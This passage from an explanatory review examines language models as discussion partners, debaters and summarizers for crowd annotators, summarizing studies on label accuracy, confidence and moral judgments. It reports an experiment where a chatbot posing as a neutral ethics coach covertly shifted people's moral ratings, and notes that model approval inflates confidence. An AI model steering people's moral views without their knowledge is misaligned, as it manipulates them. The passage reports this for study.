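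Workers 1 and 3 accept the same facts and still disagree, so the requester marks the item as unresolved. They probably differ in values, but the requester could test this with a follow-up question: would worker 3 accept a secret check if asking the daughter might alert the stranger? If so, the dispute may be about what would happen if the father asked, rather than about values.

*SafeTutors* (2026), a set of test questions for AI tutors, used a similar flag. Of its 1,500 items, 57 had inconsistent labels from different stages of checking. A senior researcher removed 21 that didn't test the intended risk. The other 36 were valid but ambiguous, so the researcher kept them and flagged them in the data.

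Two requesters could use the father's record in different ways. The first runs a parental-control app whose written policy allows parents to check the messages of children under 16 after a specific warning. This requester needs one label and follows the policy in choosing "acceptable", regardless of how the workers voted. Worker 2's mistake is a reason to display the child's age more prominently, and worker 4's question shows that the policy should say how much a parent may read. Worker 3's objection stays in the record as a considered view that the policy overrules.

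The second requester wants to know whether a language model can predict how people divide on moral questions. This requester uses worker 2's revised label, because it corrects a factual error, and worker 5's first label, because worker 5 switched only out of deference. The requester doesn't count worker 4 until that worker has labeled a clearer version of the item. The other four labels split two to two.

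Suppose the model predicts that 70% of people will say "acceptable". *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes contests that score such predictions by Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and observed shares. The result depends heavily on which labels the requester counts:

| Labels counted | Acceptable | Wrong | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first labels | 40% | 60% | 0.6 |
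| All revised labels | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| The second requester's selection | 50% | 50% | 0.4 |

Four or five workers are far too few for a real estimate, and the selection relies on workers' own accounts of why they switched. Few people are as frank as worker 5, and many who defer will write "good point" instead of saying so. The second requester should therefore publish the rule for choosing labels along with the full record, so that someone who trusts those accounts less can recalculate the score.

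## Can a language model stand in for the opposing worker?

A language model can partly replace the opposing worker. In the most direct test so far, workers who discussed their labels with a model answered more accurately afterwards, but the test had no control group that reconsidered without the model. Models can also change people's judgments on moral items, but nobody has shown that the new judgments are better.

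### A partner who is always online

Live discussion needs several workers online at once, and Schaekermann and colleagues lost many of their 2018 groups when people dropped out. Khadar and colleagues replaced the other workers with Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model from 2024. They told it to hold a Socratic dialogue, asking questions that test the worker's reasoning instead of arguing for an answer.

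They recruited 133 people in the United States and paid them $5 each. Everyone worked on one review from the 2018 sarcasm task and one sentence from the relation task:

1. The worker labels the item and says how sure they are.
2. The model, which knows the label and the confidence rating, asks what made the worker choose it and which words mattered.
3. The worker explains, and the model asks one question at a time about gaps in the reasoning or borderline cases.
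4. If the model notices an inconsistency, it asks the worker to revise the claim. If the reasoning seems sound, it encourages the worker to move on.
5. After sending at least two messages, the worker labels the item again, now with "not sure" as a third option.

The instructions forbade the model to draw its own conclusions about the item or bring in outside facts. In one chat, a worker called a review straightforward. The model asked whether any part of it could be sarcastic, and the worker found such a part and changed the label.

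In this setup, unlike the usual exchange, the worker never reads another person's reason or learns that anyone disagreed, so an opposing view has to come from the worker's own answers.

### Eight more right answers

Workers changed 24% of their relation labels but only 6% of their sarcasm labels, leaving out a few changes to "not sure". Gold answers existed for 71 of the relation labels. Of these, 38 were right before the chat (54%) and 46 afterwards (65%):

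| Gold answer | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence expresses the relation | 18 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| The sentence does not express it | 20 of 45 | 29 of 45 |

The gain came entirely from people switching their answers to "not expressed". If the sentences had all been true, like the twenty in MicroTalk, the same dialogue might have produced a small loss.

Still, a general drift towards "not expressed" wouldn't explain the result. The number of "expressed" labels fell from 43 to 33. If workers had been equally likely to drop correct and incorrect "expressed" labels, the total number of correct labels would have risen by about two instead of eight.

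The published table gives only net changes, but the overall switching rate allows a rough estimate of the correction and misleading rates. If 24% of these 71 labels changed, there were about 17 switches: 12 or 13 corrections and 4 or 5 new mistakes. The correction rate would then be about 38% and the misleading rate about 12%. At those rates, switching would make a crowd more accurate if fewer than about three quarters of its workers started out right. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven slightly less than 10% of the time.

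Workers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Across both tasks, the share of labels they were "very sure" about rose from 58% to 85%. The model's most common type of message approved the worker's label, which probably contributed to this increase. One participant reasoned that if the chatbot had understood the explanation, other people would too. A requester who gives extra weight to confident workers should be careful with confidence that comes from a chatbot's approval.

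Participants mostly liked the experience and rated 68% of the chats as helpful, although they had expected discussion to help with only 48% of the items. One compared it to "a slightly improved version of journaling". The complaints went in opposite directions. One person called the chat "an echo chamber" and another said you could "steam roll the AI", while a third found it "very insistent". (Some people also tried to have an outside chatbot write their half of the conversation. Khadar and colleagues excluded them.)

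### A comparison with 2018

Khadar and colleagues conclude that their model outperformed live discussion on several measures. In the 2018 data, workers changed only 8% of their relation labels, accuracy rose from 47% to 49%, and confidence barely changed.

But the 2018 figures include some labels that nobody discussed, because only disputed texts went to a group, whereas everyone in the new study discussed every label. This difference alone would make human discussion look weaker. The 2018 workers also labeled ten texts instead of two and could earn a bonus when their whole group agreed. "Not expressed" was the gold answer for 74% of the old labels and 63% of the new ones.

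A more basic problem is that the study had no control group that simply looked again. Schaekermann and colleagues included such a group and detected no improvement in its accuracy. Their result makes it less likely that reconsidering alone explains the whole rise from 54% to 65%, but they tested different people, years earlier, and scored the answers differently.

The model also saves less time than one might expect. It removes the waiting and the empty chat rooms, but the worker still has to think through each item. Participants spent about 15 minutes labeling and discussing two items, or nearly eight minutes per item. The 2018 workers spent about six minutes per item, counting texts that they didn't discuss.

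### Questions, counterarguments and summaries

Instead of asking questions, a model could write the case for the other label or summarise what several workers have written.

A question can carry a false assumption, even though questions seem the mildest choice because the worker does most of the reasoning. Khadar and colleagues' model sometimes led workers to believe that a sentence had to state the relation explicitly, when implying it was enough. Some workers changed their labels as a result, and one was grateful for the mistaken clarification. The false assumption pushes workers towards "not expressed", which was usually correct in this set, so it may have contributed to the gain.

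On moral items, a questioner that prefers one answer can lead people toward it. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot posed as a neutral ethics coach and, partly by asking questions, tried to raise people's low ratings and lower their high ones. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 6.8.

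Participants found this chatbot about as convincing as one that had avoided moral topics, so they probably didn't notice the steering. The chatbot was pushing extreme ratings towards the middle, where they tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for the change.

A model that supplies counterarguments is the closest replacement for a MicroTalk worker. Earlier experiments found that model-written arguments for wrong answers can be very persuasive, so it matters whether the worker also sees a reply. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028) when two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides for three turns each. When a single copy argued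 for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The single copy of the model defended the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, so its good and bad influence could cancel out. A workflow in which the model always argues against the worker's label has the same weakness. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of debate somewhat, because people in the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. But it still suggests that a requester who uses a model for counterarguments should have it argue both sides and let each side answer the other.

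A language model may not argue both sides equally well. Suppose it writes a better case for a daughter's privacy than for her father's wish to protect her. Workers who read both arguments may shift their labels towards privacy, and without a gold answer the requester can't tell whether the shift made the labels more accurate.

A model that summarizes has less opportunity to argue, but its summary determines which reasons the next worker sees. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), four models and one human annotator labeled public comments and could revise their labels after seeing each other's. The annotator revised 21 labels (52.5%), 12 of them to an interpretation that one of the models had already given. But for one comment, the annotator thought "food insecurity" described the problem better than the models' narrower "food access", and no model adopted the annotator's term. Later workers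 might never have seen that term if the models had written the summary.

A summary that names a label can also act as a suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested model-suggested labels with 410 annotators on conversations about health and local issues. Annotators often accepted the suggestions, which shifted the distribution of labels. They felt more confident but worked no faster. The models' measured performance went up when they were evaluated against those labels, because their suggestions had influenced the annotators' choices.

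It is safer for a model to summarise a worker's reasons back to that worker than to summarise absent workers' reasons for someone else, because a worker who is present can object if the summary is wrong. Khadar and colleagues' model summarised participants' reasons back to them in almost every message, and the researchers found only one case in which a participant pointed out a misunderstanding.

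### Turning experts' reasons into rules

Models can also find the items that most need a human justification. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. The task was to label each tutor utterance as one of 29 teaching moves or "none". Two education experts had written a first version of the labeling guidelines in January 2026.

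Six models from different companies used that version to label 6,595 utterances. He and colleagues measured disagreement as entropy divided by its maximum for six models, so an even split between two labels scores 0.39 and six different labels score 1. Each expert then labeled 60 disputed utterances and explained every choice, without seeing the models' labels. Another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, used the experts' labels and explanations to rewrite the guidelines.

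To test each version, the six models used it to label 4,032 other utterances, and the researchers compared their combined labels with the experts':

| Guidelines | Time per expert in the experiment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | none | 53.4% |
| A model revises them alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts check the model's edits (best version) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answer the model's questions (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
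| Experts label and explain disputed cases | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revise by hand over six months | none | 57.8% |

Checking the model's edits barely helped. When the model wrote them, its input showed that the label was disputed but not which side the experts would take, so it had to guess. The experts' explanations supplied that decision.

The experts had already finished the six-month project, which each estimated took them about 300 hours, so the result doesn't mean that three hours can replace six months. They also explained disputed cases last, after trying the other two methods, and they wrote the answer key. With two experts and one project, it is hard to know how well the numbers would apply to others.

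Reusing justifications is attractive for a crowd workflow because a good one can help with every similar item instead of persuading one reader. But on moral items, reusing them would turn two people's views into a rule for everyone.

### Models that read each other's reasons

If models can replace one worker, they could replace all of them. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. The models answered separately, then tried to agree by exchanging messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds.

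In one task, groups estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar. The average of a group's first answers was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the answer the group agreed on was off by a factor of about 2.5. Seeing each other's numbers without talking also helped, but less. Agreed answers also beat the average of the first answers when groups judged conference papers and forecast World Cup results.

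Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from talking in either of the two tasks where the researchers tried it. In the jar, paper and football tasks, the best single model did better than the mixed group. But the best model changed from task to task, so a requester without gold answers wouldn't know which one to choose.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, separated the effect of different models from that of different information. Groups of three larger models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and updated once. The score was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what really happened, so lower is better:

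| Group | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017). This 4% improvement is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from about 60.6% to 61.8%.

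Both studies therefore suggest that the gain depends on using different models. It is still unclear whether different information helps. Schneider and Schramm gave some models facts that the others lacked, but those facts didn't improve forecasts even before the exchange, so the models had little useful information to share.

Small average gains can also hide a failure to correct wrong majorities, the problem that argument was meant to solve. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among models improved on their first vote by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. When the first majority was wrong, groups of Qwen and Llama models ended up unanimously wrong 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, without communication. A requester who treats unanimity among models as a sign of quality would be most misled on items where the first vote was wrong.

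### What models do with moral items

No published experiment seems to have used a model as the opposing worker in the full exchange on moral items. The nearest evidence is *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), which reports that ChatGPT's advice affected people's judgments about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, even when it gave no reason. The influence may therefore not come from the argument.

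Models that discuss moral questions with each other are also influenced by factors unrelated to the arguments, such as which model answers first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had three models, now rather old, judge 1,000 disputed personal conflicts from Reddit. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their first verdicts separately, they agreed 66% of the time. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could see its verdict, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they agreed in that round only about 40% of the time.

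The models differed just as much in how often they changed their verdicts. When they answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6% to 3.1% of cases, and the other two models in 28% to 41%. Unless GPT-4.1 had the better argument almost every time, these rates reflect each model's tendency to keep its verdict regardless of the opposing argument.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that even copies of the same model can shift their moral judgments together. After discussion in groups of two or three, models rated directly harming one person to help others as more acceptable than they had alone, with about 1.8 times the odds of a higher rating. Discussion between copies did not improve their answers to factual questions, so there is little reason to assume that this moral shift corrects a mistake.

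The choice of model could therefore affect a moral dataset before any worker sees an argument. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, GPT-4.1 initially found the writer not at fault in 79% to 85% of the conflicts, compared with about 51% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A requester who wants a model to question workers could randomly assign each worker one of two models and compare the revised labels. If 60% of workers who talked to one model choose "acceptable" and only 45% of those who talked to the other do, much of the result comes from the choice of model.
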